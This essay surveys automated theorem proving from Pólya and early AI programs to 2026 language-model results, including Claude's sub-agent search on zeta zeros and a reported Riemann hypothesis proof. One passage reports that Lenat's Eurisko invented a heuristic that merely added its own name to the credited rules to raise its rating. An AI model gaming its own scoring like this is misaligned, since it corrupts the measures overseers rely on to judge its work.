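Suppose someone wants the sum of the first n odd numbers. The special cases 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 give 1, 4, 9 and 16, which suggests n². A figure shows why, because adding an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots to an n-by-n square of dots makes the next larger square. Pólya's questions lead to the proof here, but they include no rule for choosing which question to ask first, and for many problems a figure doesn't help.

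Early AI researchers turned this kind of advice into programs. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) traces the tradition to the Logic Theory Machine of 1956. Its creators, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, studied how they proved theorems and built their own habits into the program. After Robinson introduced resolution in 1965, most researchers stopped imitating people because resolution worked much better.

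Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM searched for new concepts and conjectures, starting from about 100 basic ideas in set theory and about 250 heuristics, such as examining extreme cases. When AM reached the idea of a number's divisors, it looked for numbers with very few of them and found the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. It also rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it had no means of proving either conjecture.

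After this good start, AM produced little of interest. Lenat's explanation was that its heuristics suited set theory but worked less and less well as AM moved into number theory. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown added that Lisp had been a lucky choice of programming language for AM. AM invented concepts by altering short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that a small alteration often produced a meaningful concept.

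Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also rewrite its own heuristics. It helped him win the American championship of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982, though he gave himself more than half the credit. But one heuristic that Eurisko invented only added its own name to the list of rules responsible for good discoveries, which raised its rating. Lenat decided that such programs lacked ordinary background knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

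### Proof plans and Gowers's programme

Alan Bundy, at the University of Edinburgh, gave provers larger steps to choose from, called proof plans. Each plan describes a strategy that mathematicians commonly use and can replace many small steps. If a proof takes 20 small steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. If four plans cover the same steps and the prover chooses each from a list of ten, there are only 10,000.

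In a passage that Ganesalingam and Gowers quote, Bundy also predicted that researchers who kept adding crude heuristics to a search program would make fast progress at first. Eventually they would reach a deadlock, because different proofs would require conflicting changes to the heuristics. Work on proof plans would start slowly but could go on improving.

Gowers became the best-known defender of this tradition among mathematicians. The prover he built with Mohan Ganesalingam solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance). One theorem it proved concerns a function f that never sends two different inputs to the same output. If x is the output for some member of a set A and for some member of a set B, then it is the output for some member of both sets. The program's proof takes y in A and z in B with f(y) = x and f(z) = x, and concludes that y = z,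 which completes the proof. The program wrote this in prose that was hard to tell from a mathematician's.

Existing provers could already solve all of the problems Ganesalingam and Gowers gave their program. Unusually, the program never went back to try something else. If it got stuck, it stopped, because they wanted it to find proofs by choosing its steps well instead of by searching.

Their main argument against search was that solving a hard problem requires solving smaller problems, each of which raises further problems. Suppose a prover takes one second to solve an easy problem by trying 1,000 options. If testing each option in a harder problem requires solving an easy one, the harder problem takes 17 minutes. A third level takes 12 days, and a fourth takes 32 years. A prover that considered only three options at each level would try 81 combinations over four levels and finish in a tenth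 of a second.

People somehow keep their searches for proofs small. Ganesalingam and Gowers thought it highly plausible that nobody could build a program that finds complicated proofs without deeply understanding how people limit their searches.

They illustrate the difference with a problem Raymond Reiter gave a prover in the 1970s. In a group, which is a set with an operation like multiplication, every element b has an inverse b⁻¹, and b · b⁻¹ = 1. The problem is to prove that if a subset S of a group contains x · y⁻¹ whenever it contains x and y, then it also contains the inverse of each of its elements. To prove this for an element b of S, the prover needs x and y in S with x · y⁻¹ = b⁻¹. Since b is the only element known to be in S, the prover mechanically tries b for both and gets 1, which is generally not b⁻¹. A person can see from the equation that x = 1 and y = b would work, and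 then ask whether 1 is in S. It is, because b is in S and b · b⁻¹ = 1.

Progress had been slow on both sides. In a lecture at Microsoft, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers said that many problems within reach of a reasonably good undergraduate were far beyond the best programs. In April 2022 he began a larger attempt. *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* describes his new research group in Cambridge and accompanied a 54-page manifesto. No program can settle every mathematical statement, yet mathematicians regularly find long proofs, so he asked what it is about these proofs that lets people find them in a reasonable time.

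The group would write algorithms that imitated people, and he strongly discouraged searches that a person wouldn't need. He said that letting a program try silly options would be "running away from this absolutely central question". He hoped that such provers would be useful to first-year undergraduates within a few years. He also listed what he saw as the weaknesses of machine learning, including reasoning, learning from few examples and using one skill to acquire another. After readers commented, he added that there had already been some progress.

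### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers made early progress by building human knowledge into their programs. Progress then levelled off, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook those programs. He named two such methods, search and learning.

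Sutton and Bundy therefore made opposite predictions of the same kind. Each expected the other's approach to do well early and then get stuck.

Szegedy applied the general view to mathematics. His 2020 proposal, which combined autoformalization with learning, listed no proof techniques because the system was supposed to learn them by practising on translated statements. That year, Quanta Magazine reported that he saw the ability to predict a useful conjecture and prove a new theorem as a machine version of understanding.

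Zhangir Azerbayev, who later worked on Llemma, responded to Gowers's 2022 announcement the same day in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022). He expected the research into human proofs to be very fruitful but gave a handwritten prover an exceedingly low chance of reaching human level. He argued that whenever researchers write a rule, they discover exceptions, and the rules for those exceptions have exceptions too. He called an algorithm "illegible" if it is too complicated for people to discover and write down, so that only machine learning can find it. Playing Go well seems to require an illegible algorithm, and he thought finding proofs was probably more complicated than Go.

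He also argued that if people could write down how they find proofs, teachers would do so, and books like Pólya's would have grown into a research programme that described the process in ever greater detail. Instead, students still learn to prove theorems by doing a lot of exercises.

The history of handwritten provers is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that work stopped when funding fell. In 1972 Woody Bledsoe and his students at the University of Texas wrote a program that used human techniques to prove theorems about limits, for example that the limit of a product is the product of the limits. Ganesalingam and Gowers see no sign in Bledsoe's later papers that the approach could go no further. Funding for theorem proving fell sharply in the "AI winter", and many of Bledsoe's students had to move to more commercial fields.

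### One method that learns many skills

Both views could be partly right if a single learning method acquires a great many separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out a mathematical version of this idea. They wanted to explain why a language model's loss, a measure of its average prediction error, falls smoothly as models grow, although particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They made three assumptions:

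- Predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta, and a model has either learned a given skill or hasn't.
- Models learn the most useful skills first.
- Use falls as a power law. If the skills are in order of use, the share of examples that need skill number k is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

If learning any skill reduces the error by the same amount on the examples that need it, then after n skills

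loss − lowest possible loss ≈ constant × n^(−α).

In a simple case, α = 1 and use falls as 1/k². The most common skill then applies to 61% of examples, the second to 15% and the tenth to 0.6%. Suppose the model needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, and fails every example that requires a skill it hasn't learned.

| Skills learned | Training examples needed | Examples the model still fails |
|---|---|---|
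| 1 | about 165 | 39% |
| 10 | about 16,400 | 5.8% |
| 100 | about 1.64 million | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | about 164 million | 0.061% |

Each row has ten times as many skills as the one before, takes 100 times as much data, and leaves roughly a tenth of the failures. The total failure rate falls smoothly, but someone who tested only skill 100 would see no progress for the first 1.6 million examples and then complete success.

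Michaud and colleagues confirmed that a real neural network can behave this way. They trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, each of which asked whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The frequency of the tasks followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The error on each task stayed level and then dropped. These drops came at different times, and the average error fell smoothly.

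The pattern is less clear in ordinary language. Michaud and colleagues examined seven language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, and found that across the six smallest, the loss fell by about 17% with each tenfold increase in size. On some tokens the error dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which they explain by saying that those tokens depend on several skills. They may be right, but the theory then fits both abrupt and gradual curves, so the curves alone can't confirm it.

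Later work supports parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn the parts of a task before the whole, and that separating examples into groups reveals breakthroughs that aren't visible in the average.

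If the theory is roughly right, models may have lagged at formal proof partly because the skills it needs were rare in their training data. They had so little Lean to train on that they would learn Lean-specific skills late, and they couldn't complete a proof that needs several skills until they had learned the rarest of them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills, so training repeatedly on the same library wouldn't solve this. Millions of machine-made proofs, or reinforcement learning on varied problems, could make those skills common.

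### How language models do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looks inside four language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see how they do arithmetic, a small area of mathematics. To complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", a model could have learned a general procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn, or memorised the answers.

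The researchers first found the parts of the network that do the arithmetic. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. A large change meant the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, a few components copied information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and later layers produced the answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the prompts.

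In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Most responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Several such neurons together can find an answer that none could find alone. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two narrow the options to 158, 168 and 178, and the third picks out 158, the correct answer.

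Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. They switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared the model's accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic and prompts that didn't. They concluded that this "bag of heuristics" produces most of the model's correct answers, and that the model uses neither a general procedure nor plain memorisation. The heuristics developed gradually over training, which fits less well with the idea that a model either has a skill or lacks it.

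The 91% depends on a fairly loose standard, since a neuron counted as matching a heuristic if their prompts overlapped by more than 60%. The researchers also used only prompts that the model answered correctly, with numbers small enough to be single tokens.

Proving theorems is very different from the arithmetic in this study. The models had to answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words of working and carry out a general procedure step by step. Still, partial rules would be even more useful for choosing tactics than for arithmetic, because a prover can suggest ten tactics and let Lean reject the illegal ones, while a wrong sum goes straight into the answer. The arithmetic study makes it plausible that a learned prover's good suggestions come from thousands of such rules, though it doesn't test this.

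### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they predict about provers:

| Test | One general ingredient | Many separate heuristics | One method that learns many skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress across fields | Fairly even | Uneven | Uneven, with gaps closing as training covers more |
| Removing one component | Large loss for the key ingredient, small for others | Small loss each time | Large loss for the learned model, small for any one skill |
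| Unfamiliar areas | Good transfer | Poor transfer | Good transfer where the areas share skills |

#### Progress across fields

Progress was uneven. Vatter, a mathematics professor, writes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that the models of 2025 could solve some problems that take people years of study to approach, yet often made basic errors in logic, a pattern he had never seen in his students. Specialised provers were also much weaker in combinatorics than in algebra.

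Some of these gaps then closed quickly. By early August 2026 OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, one of them in combinatorics, about how many points are needed before any colouring of the lines between them in k colours must contain a single-coloured triangle. OpenAI proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) noticed another kind of unevenness that month. Almost all of the most famous problems that language models had solved called for an example or counterexample, rather than a proof that something is always true. He suspected that the models' real strengths were wide knowledge and the speed to try many unlikely ideas, which suit some ways of finding examples, such as trying standard ones in turn. Another way is to improve a guess by working out why it failed. This requires judging whether each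 change is progress, and he thought people might still be better at that.

That November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about every nontrivial zero of the zeta function. One theorem doesn't erase the pattern Gowers saw, but it fits better with the view that training fills gaps than with the view that certain kinds of mathematics need a separate invention. Uneven results are also imperfect evidence of separate skills, because the problems differ in difficulty and companies choose which ones to try.

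#### Removing components

Google DeepMind's tests of AlphaProof Nexus come closest to removing an ingredient. The system didn't need AlphaProof's tree search, but it did need a strong language model. Nabi and colleagues similarly found that training on Lean proofs helped far more than giving a model useful theorems and a map of how they relate. Both results favour learning over handwritten structure. But the strong model isn't a single ingredient, since its strength comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning and a great deal of data.

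The loss from removing a component also depends on how hard the test is. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost about a tenth of its successes on miniF2F but two-thirds of those on the harder PutnamBench. Reasoning might therefore look like one useful addition among many on miniF2F but the missing ingredient on PutnamBench. Small differences in reliability compound over long proofs, so removing any of several components could cause a large loss on hard problems.

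Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation mattered only for that operation. Even addition and subtraction, which people learn together, rely on partly different neurons in these models.

#### Unfamiliar areas

The provers trained mostly on Lean did badly on the combinatorics of words, where a general-purpose model without help scored far higher. General-purpose models could also move from Lean to Rocq. These results count against narrow collections of heuristics, but they don't establish that the general-purpose models have a single all-purpose ability. Their training data probably included informal mathematics about words and plenty of code, which would have made the new areas less unfamiliar.

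A real test would need a kind of mathematics that training hadn't prepared a model for at all. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, predicts that current models would fail some tests of this kind. Gangloff distinguishes four ways in which mathematicians have created new concepts:

- **Formalising a practice:** Alan Turing turned a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, the Turing machine.
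- **Borrowing from science:** Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell abstract dynamical systems apart.
- **Solving a particular problem:** Évariste Galois explained which equations have solutions in terms of roots by attaching a group to each equation.
- **Connecting distant fields:** A link between two subjects with no obvious relationship can be valuable in itself.

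Gangloff argues that skill in one kind of creativity probably doesn't carry over to the others. Search programs such as AlphaEvolve look for the best object of a type that people have already specified, whereas Turing first had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk's routine. If language models can only recombine existing ideas, more computing power will never produce the kinds of creativity they lack. Gangloff supports this argument with historical cases and a pattern in AI's results up to August 2026, but accepts that nobody has established whether the models are limited in this way.

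### Where the argument stood in 2026

In late April 2026, Gowers gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open questions about sets of whole numbers and the sums of their members. One was how large the numbers in a set of k elements must be to produce any possible number of different sums. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had a construction whose numbers grew exponentially with k. In under two hours, the model found one whose numbers grew only as a power of k. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) reports that he contributed no mathematics himself and compares the result to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. The proof relied heavily on Rajagopal's work, but Rajagopal thought its key idea was completely original. Gowers was unsure how far such abilities extended to fields where researchers start from a circle of ideas instead of a question.

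By September his position on provers had changed. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that his group "had to swallow the bitter lesson". Language models could prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of its main reasons for existing. He had always known this might happen, but the speed surprised him. He still thought it was valuable to understand how people find proofs. The abstract of an earlier talk, the Isaac Newton Institute's *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, already defended that effort "more tentatively" than before.

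The outcome refutes only part of the argument he made with Ganesalingam in 2013. They were right that a search explodes without good pruning, and the best provers of 2026 do rely on choosing well what to try. But they thought the designers would have to understand how to choose, and models instead learned to do it from examples and practice, as Azerbayev had expected.

The winning side's predictions also need qualification. AlphaProof reached Olympiad silver with something close to Szegedy's approach, but the companies that won gold with informal proofs used general reasoning models. Sutton did not regard language models as a good example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on checkable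 answers is closer to what he wanted, though the provers of 2026 were still trained first on human text.

Gowers also raised the possibility in August that the explosion had only been postponed. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them. It also claimed to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress. Gowers wondered whether the models had succeeded through methods that would be very inefficient for a person, with their speed and knowledge hiding the inefficiency. If so, they might struggle with problems that require a deep search with many branches.

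He suggested testing this with weaker models that had seen less of the literature, so that a clever idea was less likely to be a borrowed one. Developers could also penalise a model in training for exploring too many dead ends. He expected that models would probably overcome the difficulty quite soon. In 2016 mathematicians solved the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points a set in a certain finite space can contain without three of them lying in a line. Their method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a proof from a language model that surprised him as much would convince him that the difficulty had been overcome.

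## How the discoveries of 2026 were made

How the models of 2026 found particular proofs determines whether they produced the kind of surprise Gowers was waiting for. A proof might need a new idea, an untried combination of known ideas, or so many attempts that one was likely to work. Companies usually publish only the finished proof, but in August 2026 Anthropic also released detailed records of how Claude had found one of its results.

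The result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies on a single line, called the critical line. Mathematicians have long tried to prove this for a fixed share of the zeros. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) traces the history. Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that the share is above zero. Norman Levinson reached a third in 1974 with a new method, and refinements of it had raised the record to 41.6% by 2020. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

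### Two sessions and sixty sub-agents

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first session Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. In the second session one copy of Claude coordinated about 60 others, called sub-agents. It wrote their instructions, read their reports and decided what to try next. Each sub-agent saw only its instructions and the files they named. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output in total.

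Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from the logs, sorts the sub-agents by what they turned out to contribute:

| Contribution | Sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Main ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Help with the paper, but not with the proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking | 13 |
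| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |

The many attempts produced only two useful ideas, but the result didn't come from volume alone. Unlike the tries in a pass@k score, the attempts weren't independent. The coordinator used the ideas from the first session only as a list of things not to repeat, and according to the account none of them led to the result. The successful idea grew out of a failure in the second session that the coordinator passed on to another sub-agent.

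Sumner supplied almost no mathematics and mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks this helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress, although one case can't establish that. Two other messages clearly changed the course of the work. In one, Sumner asked for more ideas after nearly everything had failed, and in the other, Sumner told Claude to improve its first result from a half to two thirds.

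### Counting plus signs

The proof relies on quadratic forms, which are expressions such as x² + 3xy − y², where every term is a product of two variables or a square. Any quadratic form can become a sum of independent squares with plus or minus signs. For example,

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)²

has one plus and one minus. There are many ways to do the rewriting, but they all give the same number of plus signs and the same number of minus signs.

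André Weil found a quadratic form that mathematicians can calculate either from the zeros of the zeta function or from the prime numbers. Each zero on the critical line adds a square with a plus sign. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair adds a term like xy, which can be written as one square minus another. So the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the form has no squares with a minus sign.

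Weil's form has infinitely many variables, so Claude worked with finite pieces of it. A sub-agent, R4, had tried to construct an object that would guarantee plus signs everywhere. Instead, it found dozens to hundreds of minus signs in something it had calculated from the primes. The coordinator did nothing with this for 12 hours. Then Sumner asked for new directions, and the coordinator proposed using the minus signs. If every off-line pair adds a minus sign, a limit on the number of minus signs might also limit the number of off-line pairs. The coordinator gave the task to a new sub-agent, E2.

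Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the annotated transcript of E2's work on the night of 3 August:

| Time (UTC) | What E2 did |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | Received the task of counting minus signs |
| 22:18 | Concluded that the count would be zero in every range a computer could test |
| 22:31 | Wrote a test program with an extra, unexplained column, which used the primes to estimate how many signs must be plus |
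| 23:33 | Finished a set of tests that found no minus signs |
| 23:48 | Wrote out a new argument that counted plus signs |
| 00:23 | Confirmed that calculations from the primes roughly matched the argument's prediction |
| 00:48 | Listed ways the argument could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new" |
| 01:03 | Reported that at least half the zeros are on the critical line |

The assigned route had failed for two reasons. First, R4's minus signs came from an object that wasn't a piece of Weil's form. Second, a finite piece of the form can miss minus signs, so counting them gives only a minimum for the number of off-line pairs, and the coordinator needed a maximum.

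A numerical example shows how E2's new argument works. Suppose a range contains 100 zeros, none of them repeated. With a suitable choice of squares, each square in the form has a coefficient. The primes determine that these coefficients add up to about 100 and that their squares add up to about 133. If only 50 of the coefficients were positive, those 50 would have to average at least 2, so their squares would add up to at least 200, not 133. The smallest number of positive coefficients that fits both sums is 100²/133, or about 75, so the form has at least 75 plus signs.

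Now let s be the number of zeros on the line and p the number of pairs off it. Then s + 2p = 100, and the form has at most s + p plus signs. If only 40 zeros were on the line, the other 60 would make 30 pairs, and there could be at most 70 plus signs, fewer than the 75 needed. s + p can reach 75 only if at least 50 zeros are on the line.

The transcript does not include Claude's private reasoning, and E2 wrote almost nothing for 37 minutes before it wrote down the new argument, so the transcript shows when the idea appeared but not what prompted it. The best clue is the extra column, which already contained the part of the argument that uses the primes more than an hour before E2 explained what to do with it.

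The coordinator initially assessed the result as probably wrong. It told three sub-agents to find an error in the argument and did not let them read one another's reports. One found a gap and suggested a repair, which a fourth sub-agent later made rigorous.

### From a half to two thirds

Two thirds was already familiar in this field from Hugh Montgomery's 1973 proof that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least that share of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. A zero that repeats m times counts as m zeros but adds m² to the sum of squares. A simple zero therefore adds 1, while a repeated one adds at least 2 for each time it is counted. If we again take 100 zeros, with a sum of squares of 133, at least 67 must be simple. With only 60 simple zeros, for example, the sum would be at least 60 + 2 × 40 = 140.

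Montgomery's argument uses the fact that m is a whole number. Without the Riemann hypothesis, the coefficients in Weil's form can be fractions, and this step fails. The coordinator asked a sub-agent called E2-pairs to find a replacement, and recommended extracting more information from the primes. E2-pairs ran numerical tests that contradicted part of its instructions, then found a different inequality. In simplified notation, it is

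s ≥ 2A + 4B − 4p − S.

As before, s is the number of zeros on the line and p is the number of pairs off it. A is the total of the coefficients from the zeros on the line, B is the total from the pairs off it, and S is the sum of squares for the whole form. With 100 zeros, A + B = 100 and S = 133, and Claude could also show that A + 2p is at most 100. The right-hand side equals 4(A + B) − 2(A + 2p) − S, which is at least 400 − 200 − 133 = 67, so at least 67 of the 100 zeros are on the line.

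The inequality has a five-line proof. E2-pairs saved it to a file about three hours after starting, and a technical error ended its run four minutes later. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the sub-agent, which reached two thirds after 11 more minutes. Another sub-agent found a better choice of test functions, which raised the final figure to 67.25%.

In both steps, the coordinator chose a good target but recommended a poor approach, and the sub-agents succeeded because they abandoned that approach. Four mathematicians, two from Anthropic and two outside experts, then examined the paper, and Claude worked with another employee on a version in Lean.

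### The papers behind the result

Anthropic describes the result as a combination of earlier work. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, made clear in papers from 2022 onwards that Montgomery's calculation from the primes had never needed the Riemann hypothesis. Enrico Bombieri had shown in 2000 how minus signs in pieces of Weil's form relate to zeros off the critical line. Goldston and Suriajaya had reached two thirds by assuming that all the zeros lie in a very narrow strip around that line, and had asked what would follow if Montgomery's argument could work without the Riemann hypothesis.

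They needed the strip because they kept only the terms that pair a zero with itself, which is safe only if the dropped terms can't be negative. Claude kept everything, including the minus signs and the terms that mix different zeros. In its note on the mathematics, Anthropic calls this the decisive step and credits Claude with the "courage" to take it.

Claude combined these papers' results without reading the papers side by side. E2 had no internet access, so it recalled the theorem by Baluyot and colleagues from memory, with some uncertainty. Sub-agents later found the paper and confirmed that the theorem was what the argument needed. The literature search also showed that Bombieri's paper already contained part of what E2 had proved.

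The result is therefore mostly a recombination, with one short new inequality. It probably doesn't pass Gowers's test, because people had already supplied the ingredients and identified the obstacle. It was still a large advance that specialists had missed, but it could not have led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's paper shows that no argument using only this information about the zeros can get beyond about 68.2% for simple zeros.

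### Stepanov's argument

The November proof of the full hypothesis builds on a different argument, which Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler, related problem. That problem concerns equations in arithmetic modulo a prime p, where only the remainder after division by p matters. The equation y² = x³ + 1, for example, has 11 solutions modulo 7. For any larger prime, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 2,000 for a prime near a million. This limit is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for the equation.

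Weil had already proved such limits in the 1940s, using advanced geometry. Stepanov needed little more than the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting each root as many times as it repeats. He built a polynomial that had the x-value of every solution as a root many times over. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, there could be up to 1,000 of these x-values if each were a root only once, but at most 100 if each is a root 10 times.

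Mathematicians use derivatives to confirm that a root repeats. The polynomial (x − 3)² and its derivative 2(x − 3) are both zero at x = 3, so 3 is a repeated root. But the original Riemann hypothesis is about ordinary whole numbers, and a number such as 12 has no obvious derivative. Without a substitute for repeated roots, Stepanov's argument didn't carry over.

### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

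The timeline that Alpöge published with the proof begins on 6 October 2026 with a paper by another company's AI. OpenAI released 377 results that day. The most prominent was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros lie within some fixed distance, less than 1/2, of the critical line. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this proof introduced no new concepts but relied on unexpected connections between old ones, including techniques that the number theorists Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Alpöge was more interested in another argument from the release, which resembled Stepanov's but lacked the repeated roots.

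In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two very different ideas from a toy setting, a simpler version of a problem in which the main difficulty is easier to see. One idea was new and gave a very simple proof of a famous relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's notes suggest that this proof relied only on whether certain quantities were positive or negative, and that the other idea was Stepanov's. By 20 October, Alpöge had settled on the sum over prime numbers that the final proof controls.

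Alpöge then steered the work towards automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another. Alpöge and Claude found a way to use these lifts in place of repeated roots, with a longer chain of lifts replacing more repetitions. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

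Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians. It has a precedent in Stepanov's argument, which works best when the roots repeat about √p times, but Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the same length would work for theta lifts. Claude also did much of the later work on advanced automorphic forms, a subject in which Alpöge claims little expertise. On 16 November they had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers many functions related to the zeta function.

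Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) describes a proof that bounds a single determinant, built from the chain of lifts, from above and below. The largest parts of the two bounds agree, and comparing the remaining parts limits how high the sum over primes can rise. A zero off the critical line would make that sum swing too far in both directions, so the upper limit alone is enough to rule out such a zero.

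Using long chains of theta lifts in place of repeated roots looks like a new idea, and is the best candidate from 2026 for the kind of surprise Gowers had in mind. Most of the rest recombined existing mathematics on an enormous scale. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, two large areas of modern number theory, among the proof's tools. Once the method existed, others could extend it quickly. Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom's paper applied it to a further family of functions, using three more results from the literature.

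The human contribution was also very different from Sumner's. Alpöge recognised the value of OpenAI's argument, chose the toy setting and decided where to look for its counterpart. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine drew a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. Quanta's *Transformation* concludes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide.

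### Four other breakthroughs

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May relied on deep theorems that people had already proved. It was new in applying them to a question about distances in the plane. Quanta quotes Gowers as pointing out that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

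OpenAI's model had an even clearer path to follow in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smoothly flowing fluid, as the equations describe it, can develop a point where the flow breaks down. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun a programme for constructing such breakdowns in related equations, and the AI solution built on it. People had therefore chosen the general strategy, and the model made it work for the equations in the prize problem.

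By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had a single example that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to move points around. One such rule sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). Roughly, the conjecture states that if a polynomial rule stretches or shrinks space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then some polynomial rule undoes it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao observes that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The number of guesses alone is therefore a poor explanation for the discovery, even though many quick guesses might produce a counterexample to other conjectures.

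A new algorithm disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, with at most three variables in each condition. People had found faster and faster methods, but all of them still took exponential time. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of another one ten days earlier, with no human input. Two companies' models solved the same problem in the same month, which suggests that it had come within reach of the strongest models and makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so finding the idea had been harder than carrying it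 out.

### Missing failures and costs

Nobody can tell from these accounts how often the same approach would succeed again. Outsiders know about the 650 failed ideas only because the August search then produced something, which led Anthropic to release its records. Anthropic gave the number of tokens in this case but not their cost, and most of the other announcements had the gaps that Tao complained about.

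This also makes it hard to separate the mathematician's contribution from the model's. In Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist ranks Alpöge as perhaps the most successful individual at proving new theorems with AI, but can't tell how much of his success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. One way to find out would be to give several mathematicians the same model, budget and problems.

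Author lists don't show much about how the discoveries were made either. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. When Quanta asked why one OpenAI paper named nobody, a spokesperson said the paper was the work of everyone at the company. That leaves open who chose the problem, whether anyone suggested a method, and how many drafts the model threw away.

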